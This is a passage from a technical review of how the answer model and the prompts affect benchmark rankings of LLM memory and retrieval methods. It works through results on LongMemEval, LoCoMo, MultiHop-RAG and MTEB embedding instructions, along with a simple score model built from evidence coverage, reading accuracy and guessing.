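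The results depend on the baseline. A-Mem beat one-round retrieval with every backbone, by 0.2 to 2 points. Comparisons with the full history varied more by backbone. Nine of the eleven systems beat the full history with each Qwen model. With Luna, none beat it, but A-Mem and SimpleMem tied it.

On the other two test sets, whether memory systems beat two-round retrieval does depend on the model, and the two sets show opposite trends. On PersonaMem-v2, four memory systems beat it with the 4B model, one with the 27B model and none with Luna. On MINT-Eval, only Mem-T beat it with the 4B model, and only PlugMem did with the 27B model, by 0.1 points. With Luna, both beat it by more than 3 points. PlugMem went from 4.7 points below two-round retrieval with the 4B model to 3.3 points above it with Luna. The full history scored higher than either with Luna, at 39.7% against 38.4% for Mem-T and 37.8%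 for PlugMem.

PlugMem's results also show that a method's sensitivity to the backbone can depend on the benchmark. When the backbone changed from the 4B model to Luna, PlugMem gained 2 points on LongMemEval-S, the smallest gain of any system, and 16.3 points on MINT-Eval, the largest. The same change put PlugMem 14 points behind SimpleMem on LongMemEval-S but widened its lead over SimpleMem on MINT-Eval from 2.9 points to 14.9.

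A stronger model does not score higher on every test. Luna scored lower than the 27B model on PersonaMem-v2 with most methods. He and colleagues inspected its answers and found that it tended to choose a generic reply over a nearly identical personalised one, apparently because it avoids relying on stereotypes or on health and other private information. The backbone's tendencies can change scores even when the method has supplied the right evidence.

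### The crossed experiment

He and colleagues also ran the crossed design with their three backbones. With the answer model fixed, changing the model that built the memory store noticeably changed scores. With the store fixed, switching to a weaker answer model lowered the scores of many systems more than it lowered those of plain retrieval. They conclude that building a memory often makes a method more fragile when the model changes.

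The main table gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. In the full swap on LongMemEval-S, one-round retrieval scored 11.8 points lower with the 4B model than with Luna, and nine of the eleven memory systems lost more than that. Two-round retrieval lost 17.8 points, and only SimpleMem, LightMem and OpenViking lost more. Plain retrieval therefore also becomes sensitive to the backbone when the backbone helps with the search. The same numbers could also be described as a benefit, because a method that loses more with a weaker model gains more with a stronger one. Either way, a memory system's lead or deficit against plain retrieval with one answer model does not carry over to another.

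### When the model is too weak for the test

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, compared memory systems on a wider range of tasks with Qwen3-32B, then repeated much of the comparison with Qwen3-4B building the stores and answering. Most of the systems prepare an index in advance, such as a graph or a set of notes. DCI-Lite prepares nothing. It gives the model the raw text and lets it search with its own keyword commands. With the 32B model, DCI-Lite had the best average rank across the tasks. The table shows four of the tests, with the 32B score first and the 4B score second:

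| | LoCoMo | HotpotQA | Accurate retrieval | Test-time learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 61.5 → 58.5 | 58.0 → 46.5 | 82 → 22 | 52 → 48 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 58.0 → 61.0 | 83.5 → 73.0 | 74 → 50 | 58 → 44 |
| LightMem | 62.0 → 63.0 | 78.5 → 72.0 | 62 → 40 | 60 → 58 |
| PlugMem | 53.0 → 59.0 | 63.5 → 57.5 | 64 → 30 | 58 → 14 |
| SimpleMem | 56.5 → 46.0 | 70.5 → 25.5 | 56 → 8 | 46 → 6 |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 → 50.0 | 87.5 → 80.5 | 60 → 28 | 54 → 20 |

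HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. The last two columns cover two parts of MemoryAgentBench, which Hu and colleagues introduced. In test-time learning, the model has to learn a skill, such as sorting sentences into categories, from examples in the history. Chen and colleagues used 200 questions each for LoCoMo and HotpotQA, but only 200 for all four parts of MemoryAgentBench together, so small differences in the last two columns mean little.

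Long context, which puts as much text as possible in the prompt, was the best method on accurate retrieval with the 32B model, 8 points ahead of HippoRAG 2. With the 4B model, it was 28 points behind HippoRAG 2 and trailed every other method except SimpleMem. Chen and colleagues conclude that indexes help small models more because small models handle long prompts poorly. SimpleMem is a clear exception. On HotpotQA, it was 12.5 points ahead of long context with the 32B model and 21 points behind with the 4B model.

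DCI-Lite lost ground on the MemoryAgentBench tasks, especially test-time learning, where it went from 2 points ahead of long context to 28 behind. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker search queries. DCI-Lite still led on HotpotQA, so even a 4-billion-parameter model can search well enough for some questions.

Chen and colleagues also expect methods that leave the searching to the model to gain more as models improve. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for this, and the sizes may not have been compared in the same mode. Chen and colleagues suspect that one system, MemRL, scored higher on several tasks with the 4B model because of a switch from a thinking mode to an instruction mode. But the results of He and colleagues also fit the expectation. On LongMemEval-S, the second round of retrieval, which relies on the model's own query, added 2.0 points with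 the 4B model, 3.8 with the 27B model and 8 with Luna.

With the 4B model, every method scored close to zero on three further tasks, set in a simulated household, shopping and travel planning, so those scores cannot be used to rank the methods. The household task, ALFWorld, was also too easy for the 32B model, which solved most of it, so Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model for their main comparison. A test separates the methods only if the model can solve some of the tasks but not all of them.

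### When one method uses the model more than the rest

Hu and colleagues ran four methods on three older, inexpensive backbones, though MIRIX on only two of them. The scores are averages over four of their test sets:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 36.7 |
| Embedding search | 31.0 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| MIRIX | 15.9 | 25.6 | not run |
| GraphRAG | 14.7 | 16.6 | 14.3 |

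The ranking by average score stays the same, but two comparisons reverse on individual tasks. On EventQA, which tests memory for the events of a novel, MIRIX trailed GraphRAG by 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and led it by 14 with GPT-4.1-mini. On summarising novels, MIRIX trailed embedding search by 7.8 points with GPT-4o-mini and led it by 1 with GPT-4.1-mini.

GPT-4.1-mini raised the averages of BM25 and embedding search by only 1.4 and 0.4 points. MIRIX, which also uses the backbone to manage and search its store, gained 9.7. GraphRAG relies on a model to build its graph but gained only 1.9, so heavy use of the backbone can bring a large gain but does not guarantee one. In the main comparison, Hu and colleagues list MIRIX with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, but the other memory systems, including MemGPT, only with GPT-4o-mini. MIRIX scores 26.2 overall with GPT-4o-mini, below MemGPT's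 28.3, and 37.7 with GPT-4.1-mini. Its lead over MemGPT may therefore be due entirely to the newer model.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the same point with a more balanced design. It tested three memory systems and a no-memory baseline on each of three language models, kept the tasks, prompt structure and retrieval limit constant, and used paired statistical tests. How much memory helped depended on the language model.

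The backbone can matter as much as the choice of memory system when the answer depends on every record in the store. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina et al., 2026) tests tasks of this kind, such as working out who owes whom after hundreds of messages about shared expenses. It reports results for Mem-agent, a memory system that keeps notes in text files, on nine backbones. Accuracy ranged from 27% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 59% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 50% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 47%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mem-agent led Mem0 by 29 points, slightly less than the 32-point gap between Mem-agent's best and worst backbones.

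Changing the model throughout the system does not show how much of those 32 points comes from writing the notes and how much from reading them. The errors Shutova and colleagues found in the expense tasks point to the writing. The model sometimes skipped a payment, recorded one twice or invented one, and a single error usually made the final settlement wrong. It handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but was likely to make at least one mistake over hundreds of messages.

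## Why the answer model favours some methods

A method's score depends on how often it supplies the evidence and on how the answer model uses the text. A new answer model can use the same text differently, and this alone can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### An invented example

In an invented example, method A finds the evidence for 90% of the questions but returns long text, and method B finds it for 75% and returns short text. When the evidence is there, a small answer model gets 55% of the questions right from A's text and 80% from B's, while a strong model gets 95% and 97%. Neither model answers correctly without the evidence.

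| | Evidence found | Small model: right when found | Small model: score | Strong model: right when found | Strong model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 55 | 49.5 | 95 | 85.5 |
| Method B | 75 | 80 | 60.0 | 97 | 72.8 |

B leads by 10.5 points with the small model, and A leads by almost 13 points with the strong one. The strong model still answers slightly better from B's text than from A's, but the difference is now too small to cancel A's advantage in finding evidence.

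Let *r* be the share of questions for which a method finds the evidence, and *u* the share of those questions the model answers correctly. The score is *r* × *u*. Since *r* is 90% for A and 75% for B, A scores higher when its *u* divided by B's is greater than 75/90, or about 0.83. That ratio is 0.69 with the small model, so B wins, and 0.98 with the strong one, so A wins.

Real models sometimes answer correctly without the evidence, from training or by a lucky guess. If *g* is the share of such questions they get right, then

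score = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

If *g* is 40% for the strong model, A gains 4 points and B gains 10, because B leaves more questions without evidence. This shrinks A's lead from almost 13 points to under 7. The answer model affects the score through *u* and *g*, and also through *r* if the model writes the search queries.

### Long and distracting text

A method that returns more text is more likely to include the evidence, but the model then has to pick it out from distractors, which are passages close to the question in topic or wording that don't contain the answer. If the model takes a name or date from a distractor, *u* falls.

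Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the cost of distractors for four open-weight models. The models answered factual questions from three sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and MS MARCO (real Bing searches). In one run, they saw only the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. In another, they saw those passages mixed with the top 20 search results. The table gives the per cent correct in the first run, then in the second:

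| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.5 → 61.2 | 67.3 → 59.9 | 71.6 → 63.6 | 73.6 → 67.4 |
| TriviaQA | 90.7 → 89.7 | 88.0 → 89.1 | 91.3 → 91.2 | 91.4 → 91.6 |
| MS MARCO | 60.3 → 41.4 | 64.9 → 43.8 | 70.4 → 46.5 | 70.7 → 49.3 |

On Natural Questions, the extra results lowered Llama's score by 9 points and the largest Qwen model's by 6, which is consistent with stronger models ignoring distractors better. MS MARCO doesn't fit that pattern, since Llama lost 19 points and Qwen3-14B lost 24. One possible reason is that an answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer, and a search result may support a different acceptable answer. On TriviaQA the extra results made little difference, lowering Llama's score by a point and raising Qwen3-8B's by a point. The effect of distractors thus varied much more between question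 sets than between models.

A few distractors may do little harm even to small models. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with five passages per question. Among the questions the models answered, replacing two evidence passages with distractors lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56.9% to 54.9%.

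With much longer text, even a strong model overlooks evidence. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the genes, diseases or drugs that fit a description. In the run they analysed most closely, the retrieved text contained 83.5% of the right names, but the model gave only 47.9%. On average, the names it gave appeared 10.5% of the way through the text, and those it missed 36.8%. The researchers suggest that the model pays less attention to later text. However, the search also ranked the missed names much lower, so they may have looked less relevant regardless of position.

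Distractors can matter even when two retrievers return the same amount of text. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) asked 330 questions about companies' sustainability reports and compared two retrievers that each returned 12 chunks. The simple retriever chose chunks by embedding similarity, while the hybrid retriever added keyword search and a second model that reorders the candidates. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hybrid retriever raised the share of correct answers from 54.8% to 62.1%.

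Mankour and colleagues report that the hybrid retriever can lower the scores of small models and of models compressed to save memory. The ranking of the hybrid and simple retrievers would then reverse for these models, but the evidence is incomplete. The paper shows the small models' hybrid scores only in a chart, and Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek R1 were not run with the simple retriever. The cause is also unclear, though keyword search may bring in passages with the right indicator but the wrong year or unit, which a small model could mistake for the answer.

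They also conclude that retrieval limits accuracy more than the model's ability does, because DeepSeek R1 came within 2 points of Claude. But Qwen2.5-72B answered 44% of the questions correctly with the same hybrid retriever, 18 points below Claude.

A researcher can check for this mechanism by looking at the questions a method gets wrong even though the retrieved text contains the evidence. If length or distractors cause these errors, the errors should be more common when the text is longer, and removing irrelevant passages should help the weaker model more. The collapse of the long-context method with the 4B model in the experiment by Chen, Gu and colleagues looks like an example of this.

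### Graph facts and other fragments

Some methods return short text that is hard to use. For example, a graph may store Bob's trip to Tokyo as several separate links, and a model that can't connect them fails even though it has the evidence. Graph methods are therefore likely to gain more than plain retrieval from a stronger answer model.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, tested this with three sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o-mini had built one graph index from cancer treatment guidelines, and all three sizes used it. The graph method was HippoRAG 2. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine a comparison of the answer's statements with the reference (75%) and a measure of similar meaning (25%). Each cell gives the graph method first, then plain retrieval:

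| Task | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 60.2 / 58.7 | 65.7 / 57.5 | 66.0 / 57.6 |
| Reasoning over several facts | 58.1 / 52.3 | 64.3 / 53.5 | 62.6 / 56.0 |
| Summaries | 58.7 / 58.7 | 64.3 / 60.5 | 65.0 / 62.0 |
| Creative writing | 51.3 / 54.9 | 51.9 / 55.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 |
| Average | 57.1 / 56.1 | 61.5 / 56.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 |

The graph method's average lead grew from 1 point with the 3B model to almost 5 with the 7B model, and stayed there with the 14B model. The ranking reversed only in creative writing, where plain retrieval led by almost 4 points with the two smaller models and trailed by 1 with the 14B model.

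Xiang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the larger models' ability to combine structured information. That explanation fits HippoRAG 2 less well than other graph methods, because HippoRAG 2 uses its graph mainly to choose passages and then returns the original text. Its prompts were also about as short as plain retrieval's, at roughly 1,000 tokens. HippoRAG 2 calls a language model during the search, and if the Qwen models did that step too, the larger ones may simply have found better passages.

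A second comparison in the same paper changes the answer model from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-14B. On factual questions about old novels, the order of the methods changes considerably:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, reranked | 60.9 | 46.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 44.0 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG (local search) | 49.3 | 39.9 |
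| RAPTOR | 49.3 | 41.1 |

With Qwen as the answer model, plain retrieval falls from first place to third, and Fast-GraphRAG rises from fourth to first. Five of the 15 pairs of methods change order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. The form of the answers may explain part of this, because the scoring penalises statements that are not in the reference answer. A measure of wording shared with the reference fell from 36 to 19 for plain retrieval but rose from 36 to 41 for Fast-GraphRAG. Qwen may have interpreted the plain passages no less accurately but written longer answers from them.

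Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, separated finding from reading more cleanly. They saved the text that each method retrieved and had two sizes of Llama 3.1 answer from it. The graph method here was the local search of Microsoft's GraphRAG, which returns entities, relations and summaries of related groups. These are the scores on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions mostly require combining several documents:

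| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o-mini | 69.0 | 71.2 |
| Graph built by GPT-4o | 68.7 | 75.1 |

The graph method's lead grew when the large answer model replaced the small one, from 2 points to 5.4 with the cheaper graph and from 1.7 to 9.3 with the better one. The better graph made almost no difference with the small model but added about 4 points to the lead with the large one, so a researcher who tested only the small model would have concluded that the better graph wasn't worth the extra money.

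However, the graph method also supplied 9,770 tokens of text per question, against 3,631 for plain retrieval. When Han and colleagues gave plain retrieval about as many tokens, its score with the 70B model rose to 71.0, almost level with the cheaper graph's 71.2. Much of the graph's advantage with the large model therefore came from the amount of text. The graph still led by 5 points on questions about time.

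Methods that return fragments can also score low simply because the fragments don't contain the answer. With the 8B model on HotpotQA, a method that returned only graph relations scored 25.0 on a measure of word overlap with the reference, against 60.0 for plain retrieval. The relations contained the answer for only 39% of the questions, compared with 89% for plain retrieval's passages, so missing evidence probably caused most of the gap.

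A direct test is to give the model the same facts in an easier form, such as full sentences or the original passages. If that helps a weak model much more than a strong one, the form of the text was the problem. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues tried this only with a strong model, Claude. They rewrote the graph facts so that each pair of entities appeared once, followed by all of its relations, which cut the number of tokens by 53%. Claude's first answer was right for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 64.2% before the rewrite, so the format hardly mattered to that model.

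### Search effort

When the answer model writes its own queries, one that stops early may never see evidence that another model finds in the same store.

Suppose method A in the invented example is now a search tool, and the small model finds the evidence with it for only 60% of the questions. A's score with that model drops from 49.5 to 33.0, although the store and the model's reading ability have not changed.

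In tests by Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first answer was right for 61.5% of the questions in the simplest setup, where the software searched once with the question as written. That rose to 68.8% when Claude could write its own queries and search the same documents repeatedly.

More searching doesn't always help. When Claude sent several queries at once, with documents it had already seen filtered out, the share of correct names in the retrieved text rose from 83.8% to 94.4%, but the share of questions with a correct first answer fell from 68.8% to 54.1%. The new search found more evidence (*r* rose), but the model used it less well (*u* fell).

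In one of their examples, Claude was asked why prostate cancer cases rise in farming areas of California. It made 13 searches, several of which overflowed its context window, and gave an incomplete answer.

This study used only one answer model, so the evidence that models differ in search effort comes from other work. Gemini made many extra queries in *IFCMemoryBench*, and in the experiments by He and colleagues, the strongest model gained more from a second round of retrieval than weaker models did. Neither result isolates search effort, since the models also differ in how well they read.

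The most useful measurement is evidence coverage, the share of questions for which the model gathered text containing the evidence. If changing only the answer model changes coverage, the models are searching differently. If it changes the scores but not coverage, the models are using the text differently.

### Answering without the evidence

When the retrieved text lacks the evidence needed to answer a question, a model can answer from its own knowledge, decline to answer, or take a wrong answer from the text. Answer models differ in which of these they do, and how much this affects a comparison of methods depends on how often each method leaves the evidence out.

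#### Own knowledge

Zhang and colleagues first had their models answer without any passages. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.2% right and Qwen3-8B got 24.7%. With the top 20 search results, the two were almost level, at 58.1% and 58.4%. Retrieval added 22 points for Llama and 34 for Qwen, although both read the same passages.

The answer model's own knowledge favours the method that misses more evidence, because it fills some of the gaps. This matters most for questions about public facts. The model can't have learned from training how long a particular user's commute is, so *g* should be close to zero for most questions about private conversations.

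Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the same passage is equally useful to different models. They define the usefulness of passage *d* to model *L* on question *q* as

*u*(*d*; *L*, *q*) = Acc(*L*(*q*, *d*)) − Acc(*L*(*q*, ∅))

Here Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ∅ means no passage. This *u* is for a single passage and is different from the *u* in the invented example. A passage is useful only if the model answers correctly with it and wrongly without it. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about half of the passages human annotators had marked were useful to a given model.

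Each model did best with the passages useful to it, next best with the human-marked ones, and worst with those useful to another model. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 80.3% with the passages useful to it and 70.5% with the human-marked ones. Models from the same family also shared more useful passages than models from different families.

Part of this result follows from the definition of usefulness. If a model can already answer a question without passages, no passage counts as useful to it for that question. A set of passages chosen for Llama therefore contains none for the questions Llama can already answer, and Qwen3-8B, which can answer fewer on its own, may need passages for those questions. Wording also seems to matter. Among the passages that humans marked as relevant, the useful ones had wording that was easier for the model to predict, which suggests that some relevant passages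 are harder for a particular model to process.

A retriever could not choose passages this way in practice, because it would need the correct answers in advance. When Zhang and colleagues had models judge which passages would be useful, each model scored best with the passages a stronger model had picked. Existing selection methods therefore seem to find passages that are useful to models in general. A retriever trained on one model's answers might still favour that model in a benchmark, though these experiments do not show this.

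#### Abstaining

Retrieved text can make a wrong answer look supported when the stored text cannot answer the question, as with LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. When that text was insufficient, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The smallest model tested, Gemma 27B, had the most trouble avoiding this.

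Setiawan found that small models were much more likely to answer without enough evidence when a passage supported a wrong answer. The models were told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the passages simply lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage supported a wrong answer, such as naming Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong answer from the passage. The share they answered in this second case ranged from 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and question set.

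A method that returns outdated or nearly right passages will therefore lose far more accuracy with some answer models than with others. The embedding search made this kind of error when it returned "an hour each way" for the commute question.

The graph comparison by Han and colleagues shows how abstention can change the gap between two methods. About 12% of the MultiHop-RAG questions have no answer in the documents. The table gives the share of these on which each model correctly declined:

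| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 96.0 | 91.4 |
| Graph method (GPT-4o-mini graph) | 80.1 | 88.7 |

On the few questions that the model should have declined to answer, the graph method was 16 points behind with the small model and 3 points behind with the large one. Its overall lead grew by 3.4 points with the large model, and almost half of that apparent benefit (1.6 points) came from these questions.

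*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions that the text only partly covers, so the model should answer the covered part and decline the rest. A benchmark that gives one mark per question cannot distinguish a model that does this from one that answers the covered part and makes up an answer to the rest.

Running each answer model once without retrieved text and scoring the unanswerable questions separately helps show which of these behaviours affects a comparison. Correct answers without retrieved text suggest prior knowledge. A method that does worse only on unanswerable questions probably supplies text that leads the model to answer when it should abstain.

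### Floors and ceilings

A test can also hide a real difference between two methods. If the model uses both methods' text equally well, the formula for the score gives

gap = (*r* for A − *r* for B) × (*u* − *g*)

The difference between two methods' scores is the difference in how often they find the evidence, multiplied by *u* − *g*, where *u* is the answer model's accuracy with the evidence and *g* is its accuracy without it. This factor is small when the model can rarely use the evidence or rarely needs it.

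The results that Zhang and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B allow a rough estimate. Its score with only the human-marked passages stands in for *u*, and its score with no passages for *g*. The last column shows how large a lead in the scores a 15-point lead in finding evidence would produce:

| | No passages | Marked passages | Difference | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.5 | 73.6 | 39.1 | 5.9 |
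| TriviaQA | 71.3 | 91.4 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| MS MARCO | 20.8 | 70.7 | 49.8 | 7.5 |

The estimate is rough because questions where a retriever misses the evidence may be harder than average. But the actual scores show the same compression. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B scored between 90.4% and 91.6% whether it received the top 20 results, the marked passages or both. On Natural Questions, its scores with the same inputs ranged from 64.1% to 73.6%.

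The ceiling is the score the model reaches with the right evidence, and it can be well below 100%. In the LongMemEval-S results of He and colleagues, two-round plain retrieval with Qwen3.5-4B came within about a point of that ceiling, so a better retriever could hardly raise the score. The 4B model scored near zero on some of the tasks used by Chen, Gu and colleagues, which is an example of a floor.

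Floors and ceilings shrink the gaps between methods but do not reverse them. However, if a 15-point lead in finding evidence shrinks to 3 points in the answer scores, chance or a slight difference in reading can reverse it. Running each answer model twice more, once with no retrieved text and once with only the right evidence, reveals the problem. If those two scores are close together, or all the methods score close to one of them, the test can't rank the methods reliably with that model.

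## Choosing and testing the prompts

Changing the prompt for any model in a comparison can also change the rankings, even if the models stay the same. A new answer prompt can make the same model read more text, guess more often or write longer answers, much as a new answer model can.

### The prompts in a comparison

Leaving aside the judge's prompt, which belongs to the next section, a comparison can contain four kinds of prompt:

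| Prompt | Which model reads it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Construction prompt | the construction model | which facts enter the store, and in what form |
| Embedding instruction | the embedding model | which items the search returns |
| Query prompt | a model that rewrites the question or writes searches | which items the search returns |
| Answer prompt | the answer model | how it uses the text, when it abstains, how long its answers are |

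An embedding instruction is a short phrase, such as "Retrieve text based on user query", that the software puts in front of a text before computing its embedding.

Construction prompts affect only the methods that have them, so changing them can easily reorder a ranking. In *IFCMemoryBench*, for example, the file memory overtook Mem0 when the researchers told both systems what to store.

Construction prompts also take more work to test than answer prompts. To test a second answer prompt, researchers only have to generate new answers from the saved text, but a second construction prompt requires building a new store, which can take days.

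### How an answer prompt favours one method

The formula from the last section, score = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *g*, shows why even a neutral-looking prompt can favour a method. When the software does the searching, a new answer prompt leaves *r*, the share of questions with evidence, alone. If it changes *u* (accuracy with the evidence) by Δ*u* and *g* (accuracy without it) by Δ*g*, the score changes by

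*r* × Δ*u* + (1 − *r*) × Δ*g*

The invented methods A and B from the earlier example find the evidence for 90% and 75% of the questions. A prompt that raises *u* by 10 points adds 9 points to A's score and 7.5 to B's, so it favours A, which finds more evidence. A prompt that encourages guessing and raises *g* by 20 points adds 2 points to A's score and 5 to B's, so it favours B. The effect can be much larger if the prompt's wording suits the text that one method returns, because *u* then changes by different amounts for the two methods.

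*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) reprints the LoCoMo answer prompt that comes with Mem0's code. The code gives the model up to 200 dated memories, oldest first. The prompt tells the model to read them all in order without stopping at the first relevant one, and to give them equal weight regardless of position. These instructions suit 200 short facts in date order, but if a retriever returns eight passages with the best first, they tell the model to ignore the ranking. The prompt also explains that "User" means the main person whose memories these are, which doesn't fit raw conversation turns between two named speakers.

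A prompt can ask for reasoning steps or limit the answer to a few words. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses both kinds, a long Mem0-style prompt for LoCoMo and, for another test called LifeBench, the original LoCoMo prompt, which ends with "Short answer:". The limit matters most when a program scores answers by the words they share with the reference. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Locomo-Plus* that such scores peak when answers are about as long as the references, which average 5 tokens. If one method's text leads the model to write longer answers, that method loses points under a prompt without a limit, even when the answers are right.

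A limit on answer length may also leave no room for reasoning. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) compares 12 answer prompts across six models on questions about documents and images. Prompts that asked for reasoning over the retrieved material did best on text-heavy tasks, while prompts that asked for direct answers did better where the material was already focused. If the same holds for memory, a reasoning prompt would favour methods that return long, mixed text, and a direct-answer prompt would favour methods that return a few precise facts.

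**Permission to abstain.** *ElasticMem* (2026) turns LoCoMo into a multiple-choice test with ten options, and its answer prompt includes "If uncertain, make your best guess." A blind guess is right one time in ten, so every method earns some points on questions where it found no evidence. Telling the model to abstain when evidence is missing removes those points.

**Position of the question.** Language models process text from left to right, so the question can affect how the model processes the passages only if it comes before them. The order plausibly matters more for methods that return long text, and it also matters for methods trained on an answer model's output. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reranker (a model that reorders search results) trained with one answer prompt. The researchers retested it with two other prompts, one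 of which puts the question first, to check that it had not become fitted to the training prompt.

### LoCoMo's hint about the question type

The original LoCoMo procedure adds an instruction to each question based on the question's type. This gives the model information that no real user would provide, such as that a question is about dates. Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without this hint, using the same model and scoring. The hint raised scores mostly on temporal questions and on adversarial ones, where the right response is to decline to answer.

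They did not test whether the hint reorders memory systems, but their other results suggest how it could change the gaps. With GPT-4o answering and no hint, these were the scores:

| | Adversarial questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 59.6 |
| SeCom | 31.8 | 57.5 |
| Mem0 | 30.5 | 57.2 |
| Plain retrieval (best of three embedding models) | 59.7 | 45.3 |

The memory systems were far worse at declining to answer, so they have more to gain from a hint that a question may have no answer. Of the 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial. If the hint brought Mem0 and plain retrieval to the same score on those, Mem0's lead would grow from 12 points to more than 18, with no change in what either method retrieved.

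Most comparisons leave out the adversarial questions, but this removes only part of the problem, because the hint also helps with dates. Instructions about dates can lead the answer model to work out dates that some methods have already worked out. Ding, Cheshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution*, tested two memory programs on LoCoMo. One converts expressions such as "last week" into dates before the model answers, and the other leaves that to the answer model. With GPT-4.1 mini running everything, both scored 79.8% on temporal questions. With the open-weight Qwen3-30B, the first scored 70.9% and the second 43.8%, which reversed their overall order. Detailed instructions about dates would presumably help the second program more.

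### Instructions for embedding models

The most direct evidence that prompts can change the ranking of retrieval methods comes from embedding models. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six open models of up to 0.6 billion parameters on 11 English tasks from MTEB, a widely used leaderboard. Three of the tasks test retrieval, and the others test classification, clustering and sentence similarity. Language models wrote 38 to 45 instructions for each task, averaging about eight words each.

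Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ranked the models by how many other models each one beat, averaged over the tasks. With the default instructions, bge-large came fifth. When they gave it the best instruction for each task and left the others on their defaults, it rose to third. When they gave one model its best instructions and the others their worst, any model could reach first place, including the one that normally comes last.

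The first result is less dramatic than it sounds. When they resampled the tasks and the instructions 1,000 times to see how much the ranks depend on chance, the average ranks were as follows:

| | Defaults for all | Best for this model, defaults for the rest | Best for this model, worst for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
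| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Choosing the best instruction for one model changed its rank by at most 1.4 places, and the top three models kept their ranks. The last column is an upper bound that would be reached only if one person chose a bad instruction for every competing model.

Even the smaller shifts may overstate the effect on retrieval. The three BGE models use the same default instruction for all 11 tasks, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:". When classifying tweets by sentiment, bge-base scored 0.417 with this default and 0.518 with "Label this example:". But on at least two of the three retrieval tasks, the default was the best instruction for all three BGE models, so their gains must come largely from tasks other than retrieval.

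A bad instruction is a bigger risk for a retrieval comparison. One of the retrieval tasks asks for passages relevant to factual claims, taken from a data set called FEVER. On this task, the same instruction was the worst one for all three BGE models (scores from 0 to 1):

| | Default instruction | "Text representation for retrieval:" |
|---|---|---|
| bge-large | 0.873 | 0.309 |
| bge-small | 0.862 | 0.507 |
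| bge-base | 0.860 | 0.500 |

The largest model is slightly ahead with the default instruction and far behind with the other. Qwen3 scored at least 0.853 on this task with every instruction tested. A researcher who gave every embedding model the same reasonable-looking instruction, to be fair, could therefore get a ranking that depends mostly on how well each model works with that instruction.

Neither set of results shows how much the answers would change, because Kostiuk and Enevoldsen scored only the embeddings. Wang reports that replacing only the embedding model in a plain retrieval system raised its accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 47.2% to 53.4%, enough to change the order of many published memory systems. An unsuitable instruction that makes a good embedding model perform like a poor one could plausibly lower accuracy by as much. Larger embedding models and commercial ones may react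 less to the wording, but Kostiuk and Enevoldsen did not test any.

### Tests that change only what happens after retrieval

Du (2026), in *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, kept the retrieved documents the same and changed only the answer format. Four small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, had to decide whether documents supported or refuted a claim. Each claim came with three documents, either from BM25 or from a BGE reranker that reordered the BM25 results. Du varied whether the answer options were called A and B or X and Y, which letter meant "supported", and which option came first, which gave eight formats with the same meaning.

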